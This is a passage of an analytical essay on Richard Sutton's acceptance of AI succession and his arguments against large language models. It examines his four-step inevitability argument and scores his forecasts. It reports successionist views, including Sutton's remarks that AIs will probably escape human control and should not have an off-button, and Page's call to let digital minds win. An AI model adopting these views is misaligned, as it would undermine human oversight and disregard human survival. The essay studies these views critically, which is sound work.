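# Attitudes toward AI succession and forecasts about language models

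## The question, and what it means to accept AI succession

AI succession is the passing of leading power and resources from humans to AI systems, or to humans augmented by AI. Some people who expect it see it as a catastrophe to prevent. A smaller group does not mind it, or looks forward to it. The best-known of them is Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who helped found reinforcement learning, one of the main branches of AI research. Sutton is also a prominent critic of large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), which covered his talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported that he considers them a "dead end" on the way to superintelligence.

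Sutton gave both opinions in *Richard Sutton*, an interview of a little over an hour that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in September 2025. For most of it, Sutton argued that language models are the wrong starting point for a machine that learns from experience. In the last twelve minutes, he and Patel discussed the long-term future, and Sutton called succession inevitable and encouraged people to think positively about it.

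Sutton also makes this pairing unprompted, so Patel's choice of questions does not explain it. In June 2025 he told an audience in Singapore that people would one day look back on language models as a "momentary fixation", and that the outcome of AI development would be an "unalloyed good", according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). In *The future of AI*, Sutton promised three points for a February 2026 lecture in Los Angeles, including that AI that learns from experience will be much more powerful than AI that learns from human data, and that people should embrace AI as the next big step in the development of the universe.

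Sutton's two views are similar in that each gives people a smaller role. Language models learn from what people have written, and he wants machines that can do without that help. Succession would end people's leading position, and he wants people to be proud of bringing it about. One view may have shaped the other, but the similarity does not show that it did, since a person can hold similar opinions for unrelated reasons.

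### Sutton and the technical terms

Sutton and his long-time collaborator Andrew Barto won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. They won it for their foundational work on reinforcement learning, according to *Rich Sutton, A.M. Turing Award Winner* (2025) by the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), where Sutton is chief scientific advisor. Sutton also co-wrote a widely used textbook on the subject and wrote "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which he argues that methods that improve with more computing power beat, in the long run, methods that rely on knowledge researchers build in.

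Sutton worked for Google's subsidiary DeepMind until it closed its Edmonton laboratory in 2023. He then helped to found the Openmind Research Institute, which works openly, and joined Keen Technologies, a company started by the programmer John Carmack, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Richard Sutton*. In July 2026 he and a colleague, Khurram Javed, left Keen to start Oak Lab. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* describes its aim as intelligence that comes from experience rather than from large data sets. Sutton's career and now his company therefore depend on an alternative to language models, which could influence his opinion of them regardless of his views on succession.

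In reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions to take by trying them and observing the rewards that follow, without being told the right action. A large language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict text, and then usually train further with feedback and reinforcement learning. The two terms therefore overlap, and a critic of language models who favors reinforcement learning is objecting to starting with text prediction and to what the finished system can do.

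Continual learning means that a system keeps learning while it is in use, and the changes last. A language model in ordinary use takes in new information through its context window, the text it is working on, but its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, don't change. Sutton told Patel that in a continual learner, the new information "just goes into the weights".

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the ability to learn and perform the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Researchers differ on how to test for it. Sutton likes the definition of intelligence given by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. He also thinks that anyone who understood a squirrel would be close to understanding human intelligence, with language as a thin layer on top. Fluency in language counts for less on this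 view than it would for someone who tests a machine with exams and office work.

Sutton's doubts are only about language models, and he expects general intelligence to arrive by another route. The journalist Hu Hanyan reported that, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, Sutton said it might take five, ten or even twenty years (胡 (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*). A year earlier, in Singapore, he had suggested several decades for superintelligent agents. Both statements are capability forecasts, meaning claims about what a kind of AI system will be able to do, but he gave wide ranges and no probabilities.

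### The four-step argument

Sutton gave Patel an argument in four steps for the inevitability of succession:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, and people have no consensus about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

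The absence of a common authority matters because only such an authority could make everyone stop. Without one, research continues until it produces something more intelligent than people, and its greater intelligence then gives it greater power. Sutton's conclusion, which is succession to AI or to "AI-enabled, augmented humans", covers both a world where enhanced people still run things and a world with no people in it.

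"Inevitable" is a strong word for what these premises support. No unified authority exists now, but the argument holds only if that remains true for as long as the research takes. It also depends heavily on the link between intelligence and power, which Sutton asserts in one sentence. At a Toronto conference in 2023, he discussed related matters with Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google. Mohammad Rashidujjaman Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that Agüera y Arcas said history offers virtually no case of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. This is stronger evidence against extinction than against succession, since a species can lose its dominance and survive. The speakers also agreed that history is full of unforeseen downturns and that individual decisions can matter, which is hard to reconcile with succession being inevitable.

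Whether or not the argument is sound, it is a prediction. Each of its four steps is a claim about what people or machines will do, so someone who dreads succession can assert them all. Patel came close to this position. He agreed with every step and with the conclusion, then spent much of the remaining time arguing that people should steer what follows. Sutton also separates the prediction from how people should feel about it at this point in the interview. After reaching his conclusion, he says succession could have good or bad outcomes, then asks what attitude people should take toward it.

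Elsewhere, in the abstract of the Los Angeles lecture, Sutton moves from forecast to endorsement in a single sentence. He says that one can see AI as an inevitable step in the universe's development, and that people should then embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". This inference needs the further premise that whatever is inevitable should be welcomed. Ageing is inevitable, but few people conclude from that alone that it is good. Jan Kulveit notices the same move in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. He expects ideologies to spread that present humanity's replacement as some mixture of "desirable, heroic, or inevitable", of which only "inevitable" is a forecast.

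### Predicting, accepting, welcoming, not minding

Four attitudes to succession are easily run together:

- Predicting succession is thinking that it will happen.
- Accepting succession is holding that people should not resist it. The reason may be that resistance is futile, that it would do more harm than good, or that succession is a fine thing.
- Welcoming succession is wanting it to happen, and counting its failure to happen as a loss.
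- Being indifferent to succession is having no preference between a future led by humans and one led by AI.

If a button could permanently prevent AI succession without making anyone worse off, a person who merely predicts succession might press it with relief. So might someone who accepted succession only because resistance looked hopeless or dangerous, since the button would remove that reason. An indifferent person would have no reason either to press it or to leave it alone. Someone who welcomes succession would deliberately leave it alone.

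It also matters whether a person accepts humanity giving up the leading role or dying out. Someone can be willing to see AI systems govern or hold rights without being willing to see humanity end.

### What Sutton says about the value of succession

Sutton's favourable remarks rest on several different grounds, and they do not all support the same attitude.

Sutton's broadest argument for accepting succession is cosmic. He invited Patel to step aside from being human and take "the point of view of the universe", from which he counts four great stages: dust, stars, life, and now designed entities. He calls people, animals and plants replicators because they make more of themselves without understanding what they make, as parents produce intelligent children without knowing how intelligence works. Designed minds would be different because their makers would understand them and could change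 them, and because such minds could design others. Sutton thinks people should be proud of giving rise to this transition. Pride goes beyond acceptance, and the futility of resisting something is not enough reason to be proud of it.

Patel replied that power may pass very quickly to entities that people do not fully understand. Sutton would find this concern hard to dismiss for language models, because earlier in the same interview he had called them a poor way to do science on the ground that nobody really knows what information they have taken in. He celebrates a successor mind whose workings people understand, and it is not obvious that any present system is an early version of it.

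Another argument for accepting AI succession is kinship. Sutton told Patel that people can regard AIs as their offspring and celebrate their achievements, or regard them as alien and be horrified, and that this feels to him like a choice. In Toronto he had gone further, arguing that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. He proposed that people might see AI systems in some contexts as citizens rather than tools, though he did not extend this freedom to systems such as self-driving vehicles. Patel did not think kinship settled much, because Nazis were human too and nobody would calmly hand power to a coming generation of them.

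Sutton also has a low opinion of what succession would replace. He told Patel that the present state of the world is "pretty bad" and that humanity's record is far from perfect. He added that most people have no say in who controls nuclear weapons or nation states, so they would lose less control than they suppose. He also distrusts the means of resisting succession, because he sees many calls for safety as calls for centralised control, which he expects to lead to abuse of power and stifle cooperation. In Shanghai in September 2025 he recommended "decentralized cooperation" as the source of both AI and human flourishing, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). On its own, this objection to centralised control supports accepting succession but not welcoming it, since a person could think succession regrettable and still judge a world government strong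 enough to stop it to be worse.

Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes at length from a Wall Street Journal essay in which David A. Price recounts an exchange with Sutton. Sutton compared AIs to children and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child that did the wrong thing. Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton answered that he saw nothing sacred about human DNA, that most species eventually go extinct, and that humans might one day stop being the most interesting part of the universe. He said "I think it would be OK" if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be.

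Sutton told Price that human extinction would be acceptable if human survival stood in the way of something better. Retellings tend to omit this condition, but Sutton did not say that extinction would be acceptable whenever a stronger party caused it.

Sutton has also made more cautious statements. He told Patel that people should be concerned about the future and try to make it good, and that it is very important for change to be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". In Singapore he said that he wants a world in which AI finds cooperation natural, and that the way to get it is to change the conditions in which AIs grow up. These are preferences about how succession happens, and a person with no concern for human beings would have little reason to express them.

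### Disbelieving in a danger and not minding it

The researcher Gavin Leech distinguishes four reasons people are calm about AI. Some don't believe AI will take over. Some think a takeover may come but is not near, and Leech's example is Andrew Ng, a well-known teacher of machine learning. Some expect a takeover and think humans will be fine under it, as Leech says of Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks. Others believe AI will wipe out humanity and find this acceptable, either because the successor is superior or because scientific discovery matters most.

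People who doubt that a takeover will come, or will come soon, hold a factual belief, so new evidence could alarm them. It could also alarm people who expect humans to do well under AI, since they would presumably object if they came to expect the opposite. Evidence about the danger does not alarm people who accept extinction. Leech describes their position as not caring even if the risk is real.

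Sutton says he expects machines to surpass people, so his calm can't come mainly from doubt about language models. Such doubt is a natural reason for calm, because if today's systems lead nowhere, nobody needs to fear them yet. Someone who heard only the first fifty minutes of Sutton's interview with Patel might think this explains his attitude. But his calm must come from an expectation that humans will fare well, or from values that don't treat human welfare as decisive.

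Leech wondered whether anybody truly accepts extinction, and offered a passage by Sutton as a possible example. In it, Sutton writes that if people simply acquiesced, they might still be of some value and live on, or they might be useless and in the way, and go extinct. He thinks strong AIs will probably escape human control and says that this is not to be feared. He writes that ordinary humans will eventually matter little and perhaps be extinct, "if that is as it should be". Here again he leaves both survival and extinction open, and attaches a condition to extinction. Leech's other candidate is Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern neural networks, who once explained his work by saying that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". This is weaker evidence, because Hinton admitted to a temptation without saying that the consequences would be fine.

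### A milder case and two stronger ones

Patel shares almost all of Sutton's forecast but disagrees with him about what to do about it. The Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both change, he said, and a Russian who was unhappy under the tsar would still have wanted to know which kind was being proposed before supporting it. Parents do not plan their children's careers in detail, but they do try to raise them to be honest and unwilling to do harm, and Patel wants the same for AI. He predicts succession but accepts it only conditionally. Sutton first asked whether there are any universal values that everyone can agree on, then allowed that teaching general principles, and insisting on voluntary change, was "all good". The two men differ less than their reputations suggest, mostly over how much they think people can, or should, steer the outcome.

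Google co-founder Larry Page holds a stronger view than Sutton. Price's essay recalls a conversation, recorded in the book *Life 3.0*, in which Page called digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. He argued that restraining digital minds would be wrong and that people should let the best minds win. In 2015 he had accused Elon Musk of "speciesism". Page attaches no apparent conditions to AI succession and treats whichever minds win as the ones that should have won.

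Daniel Faggella, who hosts "Worthy Successor", a podcast series on what should follow humanity, also welcomes succession but is selective about the successor. The essay behind the series is subtitled "The Purpose of AGI", which makes succession a goal, whereas Sutton's four steps only predict it. But "worthy" implies that some successors would be unacceptable, and in *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, an August 2024 episode with Sutton as guest, Faggella presents the series as an inquiry into preferable and non-preferable futures. He regards permanent human rule as a fantasy and values human happiness less than what other minds might achieve. He therefore goes beyond Sutton's guarded statements on what humans may have to give up, though he is stricter than Page about what they should get in return.

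### Which label fits Sutton

Sutton predicts succession and accepts it. In Toronto in 2023 he proposed that humans should not resist the rise of AI, and he has not withdrawn that proposal since. He also welcomes succession, at least in the form he hopes for. He uses the words "pride", "celebrate" and "unalloyed good", which express approval rather than resignation.

The label "indifferent" fits Sutton less well. Price counted him among a "third type of person", distinct from the optimists who expect to align AI with human interests and the doomers who want to call a halt, and summed up that type's attitude as "what's the big deal, anyway?" (quoted in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*). But Sutton hopes for cooperation and fears coercion, which suggests that he cares a great deal whether the universe goes well, though he seems indifferent to which species or kind of mind leads it.

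Sutton's statements are unclear on three points. In Singapore in June 2025 he presented the outcome as entirely good, but by September he allowed that it could be bad. Perhaps he was speaking loosely in Singapore, or perhaps he means that AI is good on the whole and can still go wrong. His insistence on voluntary change is also hard to reconcile with his answer to Price, since people whom AIs had decided to wipe out would scarcely have volunteered. And he doubts that there are values on which everyone can agree, yet his answer to Price relies on a notion of the best possible universe, which requires a standard of better and worse that he has not specified. Most of these statements are spoken replies to an interviewer's hypotheticals, so it would be a mistake to read them as a worked-out doctrine. They do establish that Sutton's acceptance of succession is a real value commitment in addition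 to his forecast, so it could in principle bias his technical judgment.

To tell whether Sutton's view of succession has influenced his judgment of language models, we would need to know whether he would judge them differently if he regarded the end of human leadership as a disaster. Everything else about him would stay the same, including his training, his decades in reinforcement learning, his stake in a rival approach and all the evidence he has seen about language models.

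## What Sutton claims about language models, and how the claims have fared

Whether Sutton's acceptance of AI succession has biased his view of language models depends partly on how good his arguments against them are. Strong arguments would explain his view without any hidden motive. If the arguments are weak, or if he has kept to them despite later evidence against them, a hidden motive is more worth considering.

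Sutton gave most of his arguments in the interview with Patel. He went through them again in the summer of 2026 with Khurram Javed, his former student and co-founder at Oak Lab, in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. His overall argument is that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and that predicting text is not a goal about the world. Without a goal, no action counts as right, so a system has nothing to learn from while people use it. It has to learn in use because the world is too large for anyone to teach in advance. He also argues that over the history of AI, methods built on human knowledge have eventually lost to methods that learn from experience.

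### Goals

Sutton told Patel that something without goals is "just a behaving system". Patel answered that a language model does have a goal, which is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Sutton disagreed, because predicting tokens does not change them. A chess program, by contrast, chooses moves that change the position on the board.

That is a fair description of a model's first stage of training. But developers then use reinforcement learning to reward the model for correct answers and working programs. Patel pointed to models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said that such a model has the goal of getting the problems right. Sutton granted that these systems are "in some way given that goal", but replied that mathematics is a special case, since its rules are known and working out their consequences resembles ordinary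 planning. He said the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. The disagreement had shifted from whether a language model can have a goal to whether the success would carry over to settings where nobody can write down the rules.

The premise is also open to a charge of essentialism. An essentialist decides that a machine can't be intelligent because it lacks some ingredient, and doesn't reconsider when the machine does things that were supposed to require that ingredient. Sutton can define intelligence by goals, but we can't predict from that definition what a machine will fail to do. If a system with no goals of its own designed a better engine, people could still use it.

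### Ground truth

Sutton thinks goals matter because they supply what he calls ground truth, a fact about whether an action was right. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, so an agent can check its beliefs against what happens.

He explained to Patel how this works even when the reward is far off. A chess program learns a value function, which is a running estimate of its chance of winning. If it captures a piece and the estimate goes up, the increase immediately reinforces the move. This is temporal difference learning, Sutton's best-known invention, and the textbook form of it fits on one line:

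V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here V(s) is the estimate for the present situation, r is any reward that arrives on the next step, and V(s′) is the estimate for the situation that follows. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and the step size α sets how far the old estimate moves. The term in brackets measures surprise, and is zero when things turn out as predicted. In his slides for an earlier talk, *Creating Human-level AI*, Sutton summed up the method as learning "a guess from a guess".

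Sutton thinks a language model in conversation has nothing like this, because it gets no signal about whether its reply was the right thing to say. It can predict what a person would say, but he denies that this amounts to predicting what will happen. Patel objected that anyone can ask a model how a user is likely to respond and get a prediction. Sutton answered that this was not a prediction in a substantive sense, because the model would not change if the user did something else.

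Patel gave the better example of a model that may write out one approach to a mathematics problem, identify it as mistaken and try another. The model changes course in response to something it encountered, although the change is confined to its context window and its weights stay the same. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel later added that this ability appeared on its own when developers trained models on long texts. He also thinks Sutton distinguishes too sharply between imitation and reinforcement, since predicting a token can count as reinforcement learning with a one-token episode and a higher reward for a better guess.

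Sutton's argument joins two problems that can occur separately, the lack of a goal and weights that stop changing. For example, a developer can give a model plenty of ground truth by rewarding correct answers throughout training. If the developer then freezes the weights on release, the model learns nothing lasting from its users.

Javed gave Sequoia Capital a reason for the freezing that is unrelated to goals. Updating a whole network on one new example damages what the network learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. It affects neural networks in general, including those trained by reinforcement learning, so it is a weak reason for singling out systems that began with text.

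### The big world hypothesis

The big world hypothesis is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains many other agents. An agent can know only a rough approximation of the world, so it does best to keep adjusting that approximation to the part of the world it is in. Patel gave the example of a new employee, who becomes useful by learning how the company works and what its clients like. Sutton took this as support for the hypothesis, because nobody could have put all of that into a training set beforehand.

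Sutton dismisses synthetic data for the same reason. AI companies hope to use this artificial training material to get past the limits of the data on the internet. He told Sequoia Capital that it was "just a big mistake", because a program that generates data describes a small world and gets it partly wrong. Javed asked how anyone would make the data for a drone that flies by echolocation, like a bat, since somebody would first have to work out how such a drone should fly.

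Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers, replied that several self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation and then adapt their systems to real roads. Javed said this works because engineers keep finding and fixing the places where the simulation differs from the road, and he would rather have the agent do that itself. He thus concedes that the method works where a company can pay for the engineers, so his answer is better evidence that the method is expensive than that it can't work.

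The hypothesis is hard to dispute, and it shows that a useful system must take in new information on the job, but not where that information should go. A language model can read a company's files, or its own notes from last week, and so pick up details that its training left out. Javed agrees that some knowledge can live in the context but thinks the weights must change too. He described people who lose proprioception, the sense of how one's body is positioned. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they relearn how by watching their feet. A written note would hardly be enough for that kind of relearning.

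Patel concedes more to Sutton on this point than on any other. A model that learns only whether its final answer was right gets about one bit of information from an attempt that may run to tens of thousands of tokens. Animals learn from everything they see along the way. In Sutton's design, this kind of learning happens in the transition model, the part of an agent that predicts what its actions will lead to. The transition model improves with every observation, whether or not a reward comes with it.

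### The bitter lesson

"The Bitter Lesson" argues from history, using cases Sutton had already collected in the slides, which date from about 2015. In chess and Go, researchers thought human ideas were the key, but large-scale search won. In language processing, statistics and big data beat human-written rules, and in recognising objects in pictures, large networks with long training beat human-designed features. In a later case, AlphaZero taught itself Go from scratch and surpassed AlphaGo, which had started from human games.

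Sutton expects language models to lose out to other methods. They make good use of computing power, but they also depend on human writing, and the internet holds a finite amount of it. He told Patel that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be bad in principle, but that in practice it always has been. His explanation, which he said was speculative, was that people get locked into using human knowledge.

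Sutton's own list shows how hard the lesson is to apply in advance. It includes language processing as a case where data beat human rules, and today's language models descend from the data-driven methods. Yet Sutton told Sequoia Capital that language models are both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. If the lesson would fit their failure as well as their success, it gives little guidance about which to expect, or when.

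Patel's main objection is that training on human text can prepare a model for reinforcement learning. AlphaZero was better than AlphaGo, but AlphaGo was already superhuman, so training on human games had not kept it below that level. Patel borrows a comparison between human text and fossil fuels, which will run out but helped industry develop enough to build solar panels. He also argues that nobody could have trained a model to win Olympiad gold by reinforcement alone. A program that starts from random output almost never produces a correct proof, so there is no reward for it to learn from. Training it to predict text first lets it succeed some of the time.

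The two men also disagree about whether people learn this way. Sutton says babies wave their arms and move their eyes without anyone showing them how. NUS News reported that in Singapore he played a video of a crawling infant to illustrate what language models can't do. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt and prepare a seal in the Arctic, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted the account but called such copying a small thing on top of trial and error. Patel had pointed out earlier that no other animal can go to the moon or make semiconductors. If the aim is a machine that does science and engineering, the ability to copy others may matter most.

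When Patel asked whether the lesson would still apply once millions of AI researchers existed, Sutton said it was an observation about seventy years of history and need not hold for the next seventy.

### What "dead end" could mean

From these premises people draw at least four conclusions, and the phrase "dead end" covers all of them.

| Conclusion | Kind of claim | What would count against it |
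|---|---|---|
| Language models are not intelligent | A definition | Nothing that a model does |
| They are a poor starting point | Advice on research strategy | A system that began with text and reached general intelligence before its rivals |
| Other systems will overtake them | A forecast | Language models staying ahead past a stated date |
| They cannot reach a certain level | A forecast | A model reaching that level |

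A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. Patel thinks language models are a reasonable place to start, and that if they reach general intelligence first, the systems they then build will almost certainly follow Sutton's design. He therefore accepts that something will overtake language models but rejects the claim that they lead nowhere.

Later events can prove only the two forecasts true or false, and they can be scored only if they have dates. Sutton has said nothing as definite as this hypothetical forecast, which could be scored: by the end of 2030, no system whose training began with text prediction will learn a new office job in a month as well as a human recruit does.

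### The position in 2026

Sutton's most careful statement of the case is *AI Creativity and Discovery*, a recorded talk from June 2026 for a meeting about AI in science and mathematics. He begins with an old joke about a reviewer who finds a colleague's work both novel and good, except that the good parts are not novel and the novel parts are not good. He thinks this describes generative AI exactly. Such a model learns by supervised learning to produce output like its examples, but it also chooses partly at random. Output that follows the examples is good because people made the examples good, while output that comes from chance is new but has nothing to make it good. He concludes that the output is never new and good at the same time.

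This argument is too hasty. A language model samples each continuation at random, with probabilities learned from its training data, so both the data and chance affect every sentence. A new combination of good parts may well be good.

He has a stronger case when he says that a model with no means of judging its output will lose anything valuable it finds. In his account, discovery takes variation, evaluation and selective retention, which means trying many things, seeing which work and keeping those. Natural selection, the scientific method and reinforcement learning all work this way. A person can do the evaluation, as when someone asks for ten pictures and keeps one. If there is an explicit goal, such as a checkmate or a valid proof, the system can check its results against that goal and make discoveries without help.

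Sutton then acknowledged in the talk that several systems "have found things that are both novel and good", including AlphaGo, AlphaProof (Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system) and Claude Code (Anthropic's programming agent). Claude Code is a language model that writes programs, runs them and checks whether they work. AlphaProof also started from a network trained on text, which was then trained with reinforcement learning. Patel had proposed this approach nine months earlier, and Sutton had rejected it. Sutton added that developers have augmented some language models beyond supervised learning, and that the limitation applies only to the extent that they have not. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* therefore described his target as "ordinary" generative AI, meaning models that don't evaluate their output as they run. Few of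 the leading models of 2026 fit that description when they work as agents.

In July he made a broader claim at a conference in Shanghai. According to Jin (2026), in *强化学习之父*, he said that training on human data had reached its limit and could not produce new knowledge. He cited AlphaGo and AlphaProof as evidence that learning from experience works. AlphaProof can be evidence against language models only if its text training contributed nothing important, which Sutton did not show.

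Sutton told Sequoia Capital that fluent use of language is "like 20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". There is no unit for checking that figure, but it suggests he thinks language models have some intelligence. He also called them an amazing scientific breakthrough and said he was frustrated that people take them for the whole of AI. He had expressed both views before. In 2025 he told Patel that their success with language surprised and impressed him, and in 2024 he complained that researchers focus on what their methods can do "instead of noticing what they can't do", as Amii's *Rich Sutton's New Path for AI* reported.

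The attitude to pretraining did shift. Sutton had told Patel that language models start in the wrong place. In the later interview, Javed said that developers could do as much pretraining as they liked, as long as the model kept learning afterwards, and Sutton did not contradict him.

### The dated forecasts

Sutton has given dates and probabilities for AI in general. In the slides of about 2015, he put the chance of human-level AI at 25% by 2030 and 50% by 2040, with a 10% chance that it never comes. In February 2016, in the abstract for a lecture in Vancouver, he wrote that superintelligence was not imminent but might well arrive "within our lifetimes". According to *“经验时代”的ChatGPT时刻何时到来？* (Jin, 2026), he told an audience in Shanghai in July 2026 that people had a 10% chance of understanding intelligence at a deep level by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040. He called this his standard prediction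 and regretted that the range was so wide.

The targets are similar enough to compare. The slides define the creation of human-level AI as the time when people understand the principles of intelligence well enough to build beings as intelligent as themselves. Sutton appears to have become less hopeful about 2030 and kept the same view about 2040.

Some of the change comes only from the passing of time. Suppose that in 2015 he had spread his 25% evenly over the years to the end of 2030. By the middle of 2026, about 18 of those 25 points belonged to years that had passed without success. Of the remaining 82 points, 7 fall in the period up to 2030 and 32 in the period up to 2040, which gives roughly 9% and 39%. His new figures are 10% and 50%, close to what his old forecast implies for 2030 and somewhat higher for 2040. The rise of language models, which took place almost entirely between the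 two forecasts, seems to have changed his dates very little.

One prediction in the slides can now be checked. Sutton extended the trend in the strength of Go programs and predicted that a computer would be world champion in 2025. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016. A single miss is weak evidence about a forecaster, but Sutton underestimated a field he knew well and a method he favours.

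These forecasts concern when people will understand intelligence, by whatever route, and none covers what language models will fail to do. Javed came closer to a dated test of the rival approach when he told Sequoia Capital that, with the right algorithms, a continually learning system with a trillion parameters could run on 20 watts in five to ten years. If no such system exists by 2036, that will count against the rival approach, though not in favour of language models.

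### Checking the claims against results

Sutton's broadest claim is that systems built on human data can't produce new knowledge. The systems he praised in June, AlphaProof and Claude Code, are evidence against it. Both began with training on text, and he says both have found things that were new and good. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

In the summer, Sutton asked Sequoia Capital how anyone could claim to get PhD-level expertise from a system that has stopped learning. Patel had already told him that models perform at the peak of human ability on Olympiad problems, which is one reason to think such expertise is possible.

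The narrower claim of the June talk still holds. AlphaProof and Claude Code are not products of supervised learning alone, and each has a clear test of success, since a computer can check a proof and run a program. Variation, evaluation and retention describe this kind of work well. Sutton had already made an exception for mathematics in his 2025 conversation with Patel, but that exception has become large. By his own account in June it extends to programming, and it may extend to any work whose results a machine can check.

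Sutton told Patel that language models "will not be surprised by what happens next" and will make no changes in response to it. The claim is false about how models behave within a task. A model can respond to a mistake by dropping its approach to a problem, and a programming agent can rewrite a program after seeing it fail. The claim still holds for the models' weights, which retain none of this when the session ends.

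The evidence is less clear on Sutton's view that current methods generalise poorly. He told Patel that nothing in gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network's weights, makes a network generalise well, and that when a network does generalise well, it is because researchers tinkered with it until it did. Patel offered programming as a counterexample, since there are many ways to meet a specification and models are getting better at choosing designs that developers like. Sutton repeated his explanation, but it would fit any success, because people have designed every AI system.

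Sutton's claim that language models were a poor starting point is harder to judge. AlphaProof and Claude Code both began with text, which is evidence that this approach can achieve more than he allowed when he spoke to Patel. But nobody has put comparable money into a system that learns from experience alone, so there is no result to compare them with. For the same reason, his forecast that such systems will overtake language models remains open. The forecast also has no date, so nothing that happened in 2026 could have refuted it.

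### Whether deployed models learn continually

Sutton's strongest remaining point is that the models people use every day don't keep learning as animals do. When Huang said that her assistant remembers things about her, Sutton replied that "their weights never change".

This was already wrong as a universal statement, and Javed corrected it in the same interview with Sequoia Capital. The software company Cursor updates the weights of two of its programming models, Tab and Composer, with data from people who are using them. Javed called this continual learning, but inefficient. The company gathers data from thousands or even millions of users and makes one update from the whole batch. A user who wants to teach the model something particular has to compete with everyone else. Javed wants a model that learns from one person's use of it.

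Patel suggests that developers might achieve this by adding to existing models. A model could treat its own fine-tuning as a tool, and reinforcement learning could teach it when to fine-tune itself and on what data. He says he doesn't know how well this would work. Researchers have told him that the simplest version, training the model on everything it observes, does not work well.

Sutton regards catastrophic forgetting as "totally curable". He proposes giving each weight in the network its own step size, the α in the formula above. The system would learn these step sizes, so that most weights would barely move when a new example came in. The network would also keep adding new units with random weights and retain the useful ones, which brings variation and selection into the network itself. His group has published a version of this second idea, continual backpropagation, in *Nature*, and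 he hopes to combine the two ideas within a couple of years. Huang asked whether the same algorithms could help people who build large language models. Javed said "absolutely", as long as they trained a new model with the algorithms from the start.

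## Whether the value claim and the technical claim can be separated

A person can consistently accept or reject the claim that succession is acceptable, whether or not they think large language models can reach general intelligence. The first claim is about what people should resist, and the second is about what one kind of machine will do.

The technical claim about language models cannot by itself establish the value claim about succession. This follows from Hume's law, the rule that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains that, trivial cases aside, a valid argument for an evaluative conclusion needs an evaluative premise. For example, someone who argues that succession is acceptable, or that it isn't, because language models will never reach general intelligence also needs a premise about what is worth having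 or protecting.

Hume's law is about inferring values from facts, but inferring facts from values is no easier to justify. Lewens (2025), in *Towards a Direct Role for Values in the Heart of Science*, imagines a scientist who must work out whether a stretch of coast will collapse into the sea within five years. A false alarm would harm residents by forcing them to move for nothing, but that harm has no bearing on how likely the coast is to collapse. Similarly, a person's hopes or fears about a future led by machines have no bearing on whether text prediction is the way to build such machines.

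All four combinations of the two views are consistent:

| | Language models cannot reach general intelligence | Language models can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| **Succession is acceptable** | Another kind of machine will take over, and people should not resist it | Language models will grow into humanity's successors, and people should not resist them |
| **Succession is unacceptable** | People have more time to prevent a takeover, and should use it | Today's AI companies are building the danger, and people should stop them |

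Sutton belongs in the top left. In the abstract of his Los Angeles lecture, he lists learning from experience and embracing AI as separate points, with a point about politics between them, and does not give either as a reason for the other.

### Logical, evidential and causal independence

That settles only the logic. Two claims can be independent in one sense and connected in another:

- They are logically independent if the truth or falsity of one never settles the truth or falsity of the other.
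- They are evidentially independent if learning that one is true leaves the probability of the other where it was. In symbols, P(A | B) = P(A).
- A person's beliefs in them are causally independent if neither belief helped to produce the other and nothing else produced both.

The claims "I need the money" and "my lottery ticket will win" are independent in the first two senses, but a gambler's need for money may still lead him to believe that his ticket will win.

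The evidential link between Sutton's two claims is weak. Whether the coming succession would be acceptable depends partly on what the successors are like, and if Sutton is right about the technology, they will have learned mostly from their own experience and little from human writing. That would make succession less appealing to someone who would hand the future only to machines that had learned from human writing, and more appealing to someone with Sutton's tastes. Conversely, anyone who somehow learned that the coming succession would be acceptable would have a clue to what the successors were like. In practice, though, people have to find out about the machines first. Merely approving of succession isn't evidence of what the successors will be like, so it gives nobody a reason to think less of language models.

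Whether a person's technical claim is causally independent of their values is a fact about that person's mind, and logic can't establish it. Richard Rudner, a philosopher of science, made a similar point about scientists in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He argued that scientific method requires value judgments, but he left it to psychology and sociology to find out when scientists make them, since nobody can settle that "from the armchair". Analysis can still identify where values could enter a technical claim and which of these routes are harmless.

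### One definition behind both views

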